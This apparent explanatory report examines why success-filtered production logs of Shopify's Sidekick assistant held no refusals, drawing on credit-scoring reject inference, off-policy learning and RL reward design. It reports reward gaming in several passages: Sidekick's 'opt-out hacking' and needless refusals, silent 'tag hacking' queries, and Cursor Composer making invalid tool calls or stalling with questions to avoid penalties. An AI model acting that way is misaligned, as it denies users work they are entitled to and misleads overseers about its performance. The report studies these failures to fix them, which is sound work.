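# Refusals in training data: why production logs lack them and how synthetic refusal datasets are built

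## What a refusal is, and how logs become training data

A refusal is a response that declines a request, with or without a reason or an alternative. The language models behind AI assistants learn to refuse mostly from examples. Developers often take training examples from production logs, the stored records of what real users asked a deployed system and how it responded, and they usually keep only the interactions that went well. A filtered log can hold tens of thousands of good answers but no good refusals, so a model trained on it has no examples of how to decline a request it cannot or should not fulfil. Some developers therefore build synthetic refusal datasets, which pair requests with refusals that people or other models produce for the purpose.

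Shopify, whose software runs online shops, hit this problem with Sidekick, an assistant that lets merchants run their shops by typing in ordinary language. In a 2026 account, Shopify gives the example of a merchant who asks for customers who are doctors. Shopify does not store customers' occupations, but the model wrote a database query anyway. The query returned zero results, so the merchant was left thinking that no customer is a doctor, when Shopify had no way of telling. The example and the accompanying figures come from Shopify, and nobody independent has checked them, though the failure is easy to reconstruct from the company's public documentation.

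### A query that runs and finds nobody

The merchant in the example wants a customer segment. Shopify's help page *Customer segmentation* defines segments as rule-based lists that customers join or leave automatically as they start or stop meeting the rules. A merchant might keep a segment of everyone with an address in one city and invite them to an event there.

The rule is a short query in Shopify's own query language. Each clause has an attribute, an operator and a condition. In `number_of_orders > 10`, the attribute is the number of orders, the operator is "greater than" and the condition is 10. A query can use only the attributes defined in the database schema, the fixed description of the database's fields and the type of value each one holds. Shopify's *Segment query language reference* lists 33 attributes, including money spent, city, language and whether the customer opened a marketing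 email, but none for occupation.

A query about doctors can run without error because merchants can attach free-text tags to their customers, and the query language does not check that a tag exists. The clause `customer_tags CONTAINS 'doctor'` is valid, and in a shop where nobody has used that tag, it returns an empty list. Shopify did not publish the query that its model wrote, so this is a guess. If the model had invented an attribute and written `occupation = 'doctor'`, the query would presumably have triggered an error, and somebody would have noticed. An empty list is also the right result for many sensible requests, such as a search for customers in Iceland by a shop that has never sold anything there, so the output alone does not reveal the mistake. A wrong response that runs without error and looks like a success is a silent failure.

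Merchants can, however, define extra fields of their own, which Shopify calls metafields, and filter on those too. For example, Shopify tells merchants that they can filter by birth date only after switching on a standard birth-date field or creating one. A merchant who had added an occupation field and filled it in could get a real list of doctors. Whether the request can be answered therefore depends on the shop's fields as well as the wording, and the same sentence from two merchants could require different responses. Anyone who labels logged requests without seeing each shop's fields will mislabel some of them.

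### What counts as refusing

Most definitions in the research literature share a core but differ on borderline cases. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl et al., 2024) counts a response as a refusal when the model partly or completely declines to follow the instruction. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, uses the word "abstention" and treats it as a spectrum that includes responses that disclaim any answer and then offer a guess. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) classifies a response by what it provides rather than by any stated refusal, because models sometimes say they are refusing and then do the task anyway.

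The zero-result query is not a refusal under any of these definitions, because the merchant asked for a segment and got one in the right format. The empty result is information about her customers, though it may feel like a "no" to her, whereas a correct refusal would have given her information about the database.

The grounds for refusing fall into three groups:

- A **capability refusal** is right when the system lacks the data, tool or function that the request needs. The doctors request calls for one.
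- A **knowledge refusal** is right when the model does not reliably know the answer. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, use the question of who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*. The novel is fictional, so there is no author to know. Put *Pride and Prejudice* in the same sentence and the question becomes easy.
- A **policy refusal** is right when the system could fulfil the request but should not. Itai and colleagues' example is a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door, which a model could write as fluently as a weekly meal plan.

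Other researchers categorize refusals differently. Von Recum and colleagues use two main branches, "cannot" and "should not". Li and colleagues group missing tools and missing knowledge under capacity, and separate refusals that cite the provider's rules from refusals that call the request itself wrong. This report keeps capability and knowledge apart because people who write or label refusal examples have to check different things for each. For a capability refusal, the schema and the list of tools are enough. For a knowledge refusal, they have to test the model, and the result can change when the model does. A policy refusal needs a rule that somebody has decided on, and people disagree about those rules.

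A request can also give a model more than one reason to refuse. If a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image, the model cannot produce it and perhaps should not even if it could. Von Recum and colleagues concluded from cases like this that no set of refusal categories could be both intuitive and free of overlap, and they allowed more than one label per response.

Asking for clarification is different from refusing, although the literature often groups them together. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests what a model does when it has access to tools (outside functions such as a database lookup or a weather service). The model can call a tool, ask a follow-up question, admit that it is unable to answer, or answer directly. Every question in the test needs a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. In one case, which is close to the doctors request, a model whose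 only tool is a database of student records gets a question about grades and should admit that it cannot answer. The model should ask a follow-up question when a suitable tool exists but the user has left out a detail that it requires.

A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether any reply from the user would make the request answerable. For the doctors request, almost certainly none would, unless the merchant revealed that she already tags her doctors. For "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", another of Itai and colleagues' examples, the year or the leading actor would be enough, since more than one film has that title. Like Wen and colleagues, they count such ambiguity as grounds for abstaining. That is reasonable if the aim is only to stop a model from answering too soon, but it blurs a distinction that is important for training. A training example has to contain the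 response the model should give, and "Which film do you mean?" is not a refusal.

The other near neighbour of refusal is passing the request on. Sidekick has two layers: a planner model works out what the merchant wants, and a set of skill models each handle one sort of task. If a merchant asks Sidekick to send a discount to her best customers, the planner divides the job among segmentation, analytics, email and so on. Shopify accordingly distinguishes four situations in which the segmentation skill should not simply write a query:

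| Situation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The request needs a segmentation feature that does not exist | Refuse |
| The request belongs to another skill | The planner sends it there |
| The skill needs more context | The planner fetches it |
| The request is ambiguous | Ask the merchant |

The merchant ends up without what she asked for only in the top row. If a question about last month's sales is sent to the segmentation skill by mistake, that skill should produce no segment, which looks just like a refusal from inside the skill. But the merchant still gets her sales figures from analytics. Whether a log entry shows a refusal can therefore depend on whether the log covers one skill or the whole conversation.

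### From request to training example

Toloka, a data-labelling company that works for Shopify, gives an example of a request that Sidekick can handle, in which a merchant wants a segment of customers who spent $500 or more last month. The planner passes the request to the segmentation skill. If "last month" means the month up to today, the skill might respond with `orders_placed MATCHES (sum_amount >= 500, date >= -1m)`. The system runs the query and shows the merchant the list. The request and the response go into the production log, and details that could identify people are removed before anyone uses the log for training.

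The next stage is evaluation. In the pipeline that Toloka describes, a second language model acts as a judge and scores the interaction. If the score falls below a threshold, the system attempts an automatic repair and sends whatever still fails to human annotators. The last step is the success filter, a rule that admits an interaction to the training set only if it was judged successful. Shopify's initial training data had been through this kind of evaluation, and it contained tens of thousands of successful production queries and no refusals.

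"Successful" here means only that the judge found nothing wrong. Toloka lists queries that run and return data but miss what the merchant meant. One matches a product by a loose version of its title when the exact product ID was available. Another drops part of a compound request. A third writes a relative date as a fixed one. A segment for "last month" that contains `date >= 2026-09-01` gives a sensible list in early October 2026 and a badly wrong one a year later. Toloka sells the service of catching such errors, so it has an incentive to emphasize them, but the date example follows directly from how the query language works. A judge that checks only the list returned that day cannot detect the error.

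The surviving pairs then go into supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model to reproduce given responses to given requests. A language model produces text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the logged response y given the request x, written p(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the request and the tokens before it. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the logged responses by adjusting the model's parameters to reduce the loss, −log p(y | x), summed over all the pairs. If the probability of one logged response rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the loss on that pair drops from about 1.6 to about 0.5. The loss doesn't measure whether a response is correct, so whoever chooses the pairs has to judge that. It also treats refusals like any other response.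 When Ross and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own data, an admission of being unable to answer served as y, just as a tool call did.

### Missed and false refusals

A model makes a missed refusal when it answers but should have refused, as with the doctors query, and a false refusal when it refuses but should have answered. Researchers call a habit of false refusals "over-refusal".

Toloka also found false refusals in Sidekick, which it called unnecessary opt-outs. In one conversation, the assistant had just broken down a merchant's transactions by both location and payment type. When asked to take this analysis further, it declined and told the merchant to pick one of the two. Toloka was right to count this as a refusal, though it resembled a clarifying question, because the request was clear and the assistant had already produced the combined view.

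Measuring these errors takes some care with denominators. Suppose a test has 100 requests, 90 of them answerable, with the following results (the numbers are invented, the layout follows Wen and colleagues):

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 answerable requests | 80 | 6 | 4 (false refusals) |
| 10 unanswerable requests | – | 3 (missed refusals) | 7 |

The model fails to refuse 3 of the 10 requests it should refuse (30%) and refuses 4 of the 90 it should answer (about 4%), so its rate of missed refusals is higher even though it makes more false refusals. Itai and colleagues use the same denominators for their abstention rate, the share of refusal-worthy requests that the model refuses (here 70%), and their over-abstention rate, the share of answerable requests that it refuses. Shopify reports a "false positive rate" for its refusals, which presumably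 means the over-abstention rate, with a refusal counted as the positive result.

The six wrong answers in the top row are neither missed nor false refusals under the definitions above. Wen and colleagues nevertheless count them in abstention recall, their measure of how often a model refuses when it should, which lowers the score of the model in the table from 70% to 7 out of 16, or 44%. They do so presumably on the reasoning that a model about to give a wrong answer ought to have abstained. That makes good sense for knowledge refusals but less for a segmentation query, because the shop has the data, the merchant is entitled to her list, and the way to fix a badly written query is to write a better one.

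A false refusal annoys the merchant, but she can see it and rephrase the request or complain. A missed refusal gives her a plausible empty list, so she has no reason to do either.

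## How keeping only successful interactions removes refusals

A success filter can remove every refusal even if it has no rule against refusals. A truthful message that Shopify does not store customers' occupations is, in principle, a successful response, and a good judge would pass it. Yet Shopify's filtered corpus contained no such message. Four causes could explain this absence, and they need different fixes.

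### Four causes

The simplest cause is that the deployed model never refused, so there were no refusals to keep. Shopify gives roughly this explanation for its segmentation model, which wrote a query whatever the merchant asked for. If a company trains its next model on the resulting log, that model will also learn not to refuse, and its log will lack refusals too.

The second possible cause is a filter that counts refusals as failures. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, a post based on a 2025 conference talk, describes a round of reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that score well. Judges supplied part of the score. The model learned to avoid difficult tasks by explaining why it couldn't help, which Shopify calls "opt-out hacking", and the engineers updated their judges and syntax checks to catch this and other tricks. This is a reasonable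 way to reduce false refusals, but a judge that marks down opt-outs will also mark down correct ones unless it can identify unanswerable requests. A syntax check will fail any refusal in plain English, correct or not, because it isn't a valid query. Shopify does not report whether it lost correct refusals this way, or whether these judges filtered the corpus that contained no refusals. Some version of Sidekick did refuse, since Toloka found unnecessary opt-outs.

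Third, silent failures can pass the filter as successes. In the same 2025 post, a model asked to segment customers with "status enabled" wrote `customer_tags CONTAINS 'enabled'` when the correct clause was `customer_account_status = 'ENABLED'`. Shopify calls this "tag hacking", and a tag search may also be what went wrong in the doctors example. How many such queries pass depends on the judge. After much rewriting of their instructions, Shopify's judges reached an agreement of 0.61 with human experts on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts reached only 0.69 with each other. On a different measure, Toloka reports that the segmentation judge's average accuracy across classes of response rose from 75% to 89% in a month. If 89% held for bad responses, 11 in every 100 of them would still pass.

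Finally, some merchants never ask because they assume Sidekick can't do what they want. A merchant who assumes that it can't filter by occupation won't type the request, so it won't appear in any log. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with Sidekick. Lending data can have a similar gap. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, used data on a credit product whose provider turned some people away when they first enquired, before they could apply. Crook and Banasik believed there were very few of these people but had no information about them.

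| Cause | Request in the log? | Correct refusal in the log? | What reaches the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never refused | Yes | No | Nothing, if the failure was visible |
| The filter counts refusals as failures | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| A silent failure passes | Yes | No | The request with a wrong response |
| The user never asked | No | No | Nothing |

### A log of 100,000 requests

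Write each log entry as (x, y, s), where x is the request, y is the response, and s is 1 if the filter judged the interaction successful and 0 if not. Training keeps only the entries with s = 1. The share of the training set taken up by request x with response y is then proportional to

p(x) · π₀(y | x) · q(x, y)

Here p(x) is how often users make the request, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the deployed model gives that response, and q(x, y) is the probability that the filter passes it. If any factor is zero, the pair never appears. For a correct refusal, π₀ is zero when the model never refuses, q is zero when the filter rejects refusals, and p(x) is zero when nobody makes the request. A silent failure differs in that q is too high for a response the filter should have dropped.

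This example uses invented numbers to show how these factors combine. Suppose a log has 100,000 requests, of which 97,000 are answerable and 3,000 are not. For simplicity, the model answers all the answerable ones correctly, and it refuses none of the others. In 1,800 of the unanswerable cases, it fails visibly, with an error or an obviously wrong result, and the filter drops the interaction. In the other 1,200, it fails silently, and the filter keeps the interaction. The training set then has 98,200 examples, including no refusals and 1,200 that pair an unanswerable request with a query.

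The filter has cut the share of wrong responses from 3% to 1.2%. But every unanswerable request left in the training set is paired with a query, so fine-tuning on those 1,200 pairs makes the model less likely to refuse requests it should refuse.

A better judge would only partly help. If it caught all 1,200 silent failures, the training set would consist of 97,000 correct queries, still with no refusals. Those examples wouldn't push the model towards a bad query for the doctors request, but in every one of them, the response to a merchant's request would still be a query.

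The gap is also hard to notice because developers often test a model on examples held back from the same corpus. On a representative sample of these 98,200 examples, a model that reproduced every silent failure would score 100%, while one that correctly refused every unanswerable request would score 98.8%. Shopify notes that the zero-result segments never showed up in its training metrics, possibly for this reason.

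A natural response is to give more weight to whatever refusals the log does contain. The standard way to do this is an importance weight, the probability that a response should have divided by the probability that it had when the system made the log:

w = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

Suppose the deployed model had refused one unanswerable request in a thousand, the filter had passed those refusals, and the developer wanted a refusal rate of 90% on such requests. The 3,000 unanswerable requests would yield about three refusals, each with a weight of 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, for a total weight of 2,700. This could work in principle, but three examples would have to represent every kind of refusal, and any odd wording in one of them would count 900 times. When π₀ is zero, the weight is undefined, and no reweighting can recover refusals that are not in the data.

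A language model gives every possible response some probability, so π₀ reaches zero only if the sampling software discards unlikely tokens. In a log of this size, though, a tiny probability has almost the same effect as zero. If the model refuses an unanswerable request once in a million times, there is a 99.7% chance that 3,000 such requests will produce no refusals.

### What the log did contain

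When Shopify's engineers merged their production examples with refusal examples from Toloka's annotators, they found similar requests in both sets with opposite labels. The requests were labelled as successes in the production data, but the annotators had marked them as ones to refuse. If the annotators were right about even some of these, the production data contained failures labelled as successes. That would contradict Shopify's stronger claim that "Production data, by construction, cannot contain the failures you're trying to train away."

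Some of the conflicts may have an innocent explanation. Shopify does not say how many there were, and it refers both to "the same query" and to "semantically similar requests". If the requests came from shops with different metafields, both labels could be right. Annotators also make mistakes. But these explanations are unlikely to account for every conflict, because the model readily wrote queries for impossible requests.

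The log also contained visible failures. Toloka's annotators receive low-scoring conversations, which someone must have stored, as well as conversations that merchants gave a thumbs-down. Shopify seems to use "production data" to mean the filtered corpus in one place and the whole log in another.

The log of a model that never refuses contains no correct refusals, by definition. This narrower claim is enough to explain why Shopify had none. If only the refusals are missing, a developer can keep the merchants' own requests and write refusals for them, rather than inventing requests and guessing how merchants would phrase them. In the invented example, 3,000 genuine unanswerable requests are available. The 1,800 that failed visibly are in the discard pile, where a developer can review them. The 1,200 that failed silently are harder to find because they are in the training set, where they make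 up about one in every 82 examples.

### Reject inference in credit scoring

Lenders have had a version of this problem for decades. A bank scores loan applicants with a model trained on past loans, but it has no repayment records for the applicants it rejected. Statisticians call the attempt to infer how those applicants would have repaid "reject inference". The assistant's gap, unlike the bank's, comes from never refusing, but in both cases the system's past decisions determined which examples exist.

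*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the gap using unusual data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some that it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66% fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% for the 39,579 applications that Monedo had accepted in the ordinary way.

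Reweighting is a common remedy. As Crook and Banasik describe it, the lender sorts applicants into bands by how likely they were to be accepted. If a band has A accepted and R rejected applicants, each accepted one gets a weight of (R + A) / A. With 100 accepted and 300 rejected, each accepted applicant counts four times. If no one in a band was accepted, the formula divides by zero, as it does for the missing refusals. Kozodoi and colleagues also note that a reweighted training set still has nothing from the regions where the lender rejected everyone.

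Even where the weights exist, they don't seem to improve the model much. Crook and Banasik had data from a lender that had temporarily accepted almost everybody, so they could check the method against real repayments. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one. A model trained only on applicants the lender would normally have accepted scored 0.782, reweighting lowered this to 0.777, and a model trained on everyone scored 0.784. When they simulated a lender that accepted only the safest fifth of applicants, reweighting cut the score from 0.782 to 0.737. A later overview of such studies, in *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), found no significant improvement from reweighting in any of them. Kozodoi and colleagues did get a small improvement on the Monedo data, from 0.798 to 0.804.

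Another remedy is to guess the missing outcomes. In the simplest version, a model trained on accepted applicants labels the rejected ones, and the lender then trains a new model on both groups. Crook and Banasik called this "both useless and harmless". Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can reject inference ever work?*, concluded that the distribution of rejected applicants cannot help without additional assumptions. The equivalent for Sidekick would be to have the model that never refused identify the requests it should have refused, with no other information, and there is little reason to expect it to do that well.

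Cruder guesses can make a model worse. When Kozodoi and colleagues labelled every rejected applicant as bad, the score fell from 0.798 to 0.668, the worst result of any method they tried. A developer who turned every failed interaction into a refusal example would make a similar mistake, because many failures are bad queries for answerable requests. The method Kozodoi and colleagues developed did best, at 0.817. It leaves out rejected applicants who are too unlike the accepted ones or too similar to them, and labels the rest only where the labelling model is confident. Selective labelling carries over to assistants, and Shopify later did something similar by accepting a new label only when several judges agreed. Even so, Kozodoi and colleagues call the potential of reject inference modest and found more to gain from fixing how lenders test their models.

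In Crook and Banasik's simulation of the strict lender, a model classified 89% of applicants correctly when they tested it on other accepted applicants, but 70% when they tested it on all applicants. A developer who tests an assistant only on logged successes should expect a similarly inflated score, so the test set needs unanswerable requests from outside the filtered corpus.

The developer can fill in missing examples much more easily than the bank can. The bank can't tell from a rejected application whether the person would have repaid. It has to make the loan, as Monedo did, or look for the person's record with other lenders. But someone who reads the doctors request and can see the shop's fields knows immediately that no query will answer it, and can write the missing refusal. Credit scoring has a problem like the missing shop fields when lenders based decisions on something they did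 not record. Reject inference then rests entirely on expert judgement, according to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

### Learning from actions that the system never took

The closest formal match comes from research on systems that learn from logs of their own decisions, such as recommenders and voice assistants. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, describe a system that sees a context x, takes an action y and receives a reward r. A policy gives the probability of each action in each context. To estimate how well a new policy π would have done, researchers often use the log of the old policy π₀ and average the rewards with the same importance weights as before:

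R̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ

This estimate is correct on average if the old policy has full support, meaning it gave some probability to every action the new policy might take. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out the reward the new policy would have earned from actions the old policy never tried.

The invented log ranks two policies in the wrong order if the reward is 1 for an interaction that passed the filter and 0 for one that didn't. The first policy behaves like the deployed model. The second answers the same 97,000 requests and refuses the other 3,000. Scored from the log, the first gets 0.982, because the 1,200 silent failures count as successes, and the second gets 0.970, because the log contains no rewarded refusals. With correct scoring, the first would get 0.970 and the second 1.000.

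A bigger log with the same gap would not fix this. Sachdeva and colleagues define a policy's support divergence as the average probability it gives to actions the old policy never took. They prove that, even with unlimited data, a learner can choose a policy that falls short of the best one by at least the largest support divergence among the available policies, multiplied by the range of possible rewards. In the example, the policy that refuses has the largest support divergence, 0.03, and the reward range is 1, so the minimum shortfall is 0.03, the same amount the developer loses by trusting the log.

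They compare three remedies, using a set of labelled images and a set of credit-card transactions from which they removed any action that the old policy took with a probability below 0.01:

- **Restrict the actions.** The new policy may take only actions that the old one took in the same context. This did poorly in their tests, probably because it often ruled out the best action. For an assistant that never refused, it would rule out refusing for good.
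- **Restrict the policies.** The new policy may take untried actions, but only up to a set total probability. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend this one, since it performed well and doesn't need a model of the missing rewards. It suits a recommender, whose untried actions are mostly bad ones. For refusals it is the wrong way round: with a limit of 1%, the assistant could refuse at most 1,000 of the 100,000 requests, when 3,000 call for it.
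- **Estimate the missing rewards.** The developer either assumes the worst about untried actions or predicts their rewards from the logged ones. Prediction usually did better, but it deteriorated when the predicting model had less information to work with.

Estimating the missing rewards is the remedy that also works for refusals, as long as the estimate uses information from outside the log. An annotator with the schema, or a judge that has seen correct examples, can estimate how good a refusal would have been. A model that predicts rewards from a log without refusals has little evidence for this. Assuming the lowest reward for untried actions would not help either, because when rewards range from 0 to 1, that leaves those actions at zero, which is how refusals lost in the example.

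Sachdeva and colleagues give a procedure for adding such estimates to the data. For each logged context, it draws an action that the old policy never took and adds it to the training set with an estimated reward. If the action is a refusal and the reward comes from someone who knows what the system can do, the result is a synthetic refusal example built on a real request. Another option is to collect new data by trying actions live. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) pairs this with learning from old logs. For Sidekick, this would mean deploying a model that sometimes refuses and checking which refusals were right.

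All methods that work from a log need a recorded context. They can supply a refusal for the merchant who asked for doctors, but if no merchant had typed that question, someone would have to make up both the request and the response.

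## What failed interactions and live traffic can supply

A developer who keeps the failed interactions can correct them and train on the corrections. In the hypothetical log of 100,000 requests, this could turn up to 1,800 visible failures into refusal examples. Shopify has a process like this, although it claims that production data cannot contain such failures.

### Repairing failed conversations

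Shopify describes the loop in a post about another part of Sidekick, which answers merchants' questions by querying their shop's data. The loop runs every day on anonymized conversations:

1. A judge scores conversations for completeness, execution, response quality and safety, and picks out the low scorers.
2. A panel of models critiques each low-scoring conversation.
3. An arbiter merges the critiques into a single repair instruction.
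4. The system inserts this instruction before the merchant's message and replays the conversation from there.
5. The judge scores the replay. If it passes, it becomes training data. If it fails again, it goes to Toloka's annotators.

Shopify then fine-tunes a smaller model on the successful replays, including the reasoning behind each response, and trains it further with reinforcement learning. The company reports that the smaller model surpassed the large general-purpose one it started with, but gives no scores.

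Shopify does not say whether the loop has produced any refusals, but it could. For the doctors request, the critics would have to detect that there is no occupation field. The arbiter might then write "Tell the merchant that Shopify does not store occupations", and the replay would end in a correct refusal. The judge would still have to pass it, which is less certain. Shopify recommends testing a judge by deliberately making one behaviour worse, such as having the system stop trying to fulfil the user's goal, and checking that the matching score falls. A judge that passes this test could also mark down correct refusals, unless it can identify which goals are impossible.

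The annotators work on two streams. In the first, which Toloka calls "Zero Scores", they assess a conversation without seeing the judge's verdict and suggest how to fix it. These corrections become training examples. In the second, "Thumbs Down", they analyse conversations that merchants flagged, look for spikes in complaints after a new release, and alert the responsible team. Toloka describes this stream mainly as a way to find faults in the product. The annotators also found unnecessary opt-outs, so a model can learn from their corrections when not to refuse.

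### Failures that nobody flags

Both streams include only failures that someone or something noticed. The 1,200 silent failures in the invented log had already passed the judge, and the merchants who received those empty lists had little reason to complain.

Language models tend to be lenient judges. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2026) tested 26 models on real conversations from a Chinese assistant, half of which had drawn a good reaction from the user and half a bad one. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized 89.1% of the good interactions but only 61.5% of the bad ones, and all 26 leaned towards approval. Many of the bad responses were too long or insensitive rather than wrong, so these rates don't carry over directly to database queries, and newer models may do better. The doctors request is also much easier to judge for a model that can look up the schema than for one that sees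 only the conversation.

Users rarely flag the failures that the judge misses. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues found 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16%. At that rate, the 3,000 unanswerable requests in the invented log would bring about five. Users far more often repeated themselves (10,337 times) or rephrased the request (4,773 times). A merchant who tries "doctors", then "physicians", then "people who work in medicine" gives a useful signal, but it doesn't reveal whether the request was impossible or the query was just bad. If she gives up after the first empty list, she leaves no signal.

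Random sampling can find some of these cases. Shopify advises developers to have experts label randomly chosen traffic as well as selected examples. In the invented log, a random sample of 1,000 interactions that passed the filter would include about 12 silent failures. Random sampling is slow, but it doesn't depend on the judge or the merchant. No method in this section can find requests that merchants never made.

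### How much users' reactions reveal

If explicit feedback is scarce, a developer can look for implicit feedback, such as a complaint in the user's next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested its value on two large public collections of conversations. They found responses that had drawn a complaint, had a stronger model write new ones, and fine-tuned two small models on the results. To check whether complaints identify the most useful examples to learn from, they did the same with responses chosen at random. Results were mixed on a test of short questions. On a harder test, the random set did better in all four comparisons, though sometimes only slightly.

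Complaints were also a poor guide to refusals. Fewer than 3% of responses in either collection were refusals, and the share was about the same whether users had reacted well, badly or not at all. Liu and colleagues also found that users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request, so training on praised responses would reward the model for complying when it should have refused.

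Users also can't report failures they can't see. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, fine-tuned small models every night on the day's conversations that seemed to have pleased the user. In one experiment, the model handled customer-service requests from simulated customers who could not see the company's database. When one customer asked it to cancel all their upcoming flights, it didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it anyway and the conversation became a training example. Of the conversations selected for training, 80% were failures. The larger of the two models fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. It still fell to 13% when trained only on true successes, so false thanks explain only part of the decline. Shopify's merchants are in a similar position when they don't know which fields the database has, and they may sincerely thank Sidekick for an empty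 list.

Asking for a clear verdict helps when the user can judge the result. In Kongsilp's simulated online shop, an early version of the model that read users' reactions often mistook a polite "thank you so much for trying" for approval. A later version, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, reduced these misreadings from 15.8% to 1.0%. But clear approval was so rare that the shopping model learned from only about two attempts a day, and its early gains faded within two months.

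*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a related bias in production: users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. For this reason, *CharacterFlywheel* used models of user approval only to help rank candidate responses, not as a direct reward. A refusal never leads to that concrete answer, so it would probably get even less approval than a clarifying question.

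Other results are more encouraging. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports substantial improvements from training on users' explicit reactions to recommendations and on instructions they gave during the conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from the wording of a complaint. The method compares the probability of each token in the original response with and without the user's next message as context, and training lowers the probability of tokens that the message made less likely. If a merchant replied "But you don't know what my customers do for a living", this could teach the model a good deal about the doctors request, but she would have to know already that the model lacked this information.

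### Rewarding a refusal

Reinforcement learning lets a model try responses that the log doesn't contain. Shopify uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each request, the model generates a group of responses, judges give each one a reward r, and training favours those that beat the group's average. The usual measure is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

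Training raises the probability of responses with a positive A and lowers that of the others. Suppose the model responds to the doctors request eight times, with seven queries that score 0 and one refusal that scores 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The refusal therefore gets an A of about 2.6 and each query gets about −0.4, so a single good refusal is enough for training to make refusing this request more likely.

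But if all eight responses are queries that score 0, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that refuses such requests once in a thousand times will produce at least one refusal in only 0.8% of groups of eight, compared with 57% for a model that refuses 10% of the time. So even developers who plan to rely on reinforcement learning have good reason to start with supervised refusal examples.

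### When to suggest nothing

Code-completion products have put a similar idea into practice with live users. The Tab model in Cursor, a code editor, predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. The model has to show nothing when it can't make a useful guess. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

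0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. A developer who wants a threshold t can set the three rewards to 1 − t, −t and 0. Each update needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions to users throughout the day, and each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. This is feasible for a product with more than 400 million requests a day, but few assistants have that much traffic.

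GitHub faced the same problem with Copilot's next edit suggestions. It first trained the model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review, which contained almost no cases where the right action was to leave the code alone. Even so, the model often did nothing. GitHub thinks this was because the data didn't show how people edit unfinished code. A lack of negative examples therefore doesn't always make a model act too often, because other gaps in the data can have the opposite effect.

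GitHub then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers and later added reinforcement learning, with a large model grading the suggestions. When users complained of too many suggestions, it added "no-edit" examples and adjusted its thresholds. The table compares each release with the previous model. The last column multiplies the percentages together, assuming they are relative.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied accepted suggestions |
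|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In Cursor's release and Copilot's May release, programmers saw about a fifth fewer suggestions but accepted about as many as before, so most of the missing suggestions probably would not have helped. The companies reported these figures themselves, and acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality because programmers sometimes delete a suggestion after accepting it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code.

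A merchant can't check an empty list the way a programmer can usually check a suggestion against the code on the screen. If merchants accepted the result of the doctors query 60% of the time, Cursor's simplified reward would give the query an average of 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, while a refusal would get 0, so reinforcement learning would make the silent failure more common.

### Explaining instead of attempting

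Sidekick had the opposite problem, the opt-out hacking described earlier. Its reward at the time came partly from judges and partly from automatic checks for valid syntax and agreement with the database schema.

Shopify doesn't publish the scores involved, but explaining could score higher than attempting a hard task. Suppose a correct query scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and a polite explanation scores 0.4. On any task where the model writes a correct query less than 40% of the time, it scores higher on average by explaining. An explanation gets the same score whether the request is hard or impossible. To fix this, the judge could give a refusal 1 when the request is unanswerable and 0 when it isn't, but that requires a reliable way to tell which requests are unanswerable.

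Cursor ran into two versions of this problem with Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since these carried no penalty. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

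After Shopify updated its checks and judges, accuracy on the syntax checks rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation, presumably with human ratings, rose from 0.66 to 0.75. With these fixes, the model trained with reinforcement learning matched the one trained only by supervised fine-tuning on the quality of whole conversations but, on Shopify's evidence, did not yet surpass it. Shopify gives no opt-out rates from before or after the changes, so we can't tell how much they reduced opting out.

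### Harmful requests and privacy

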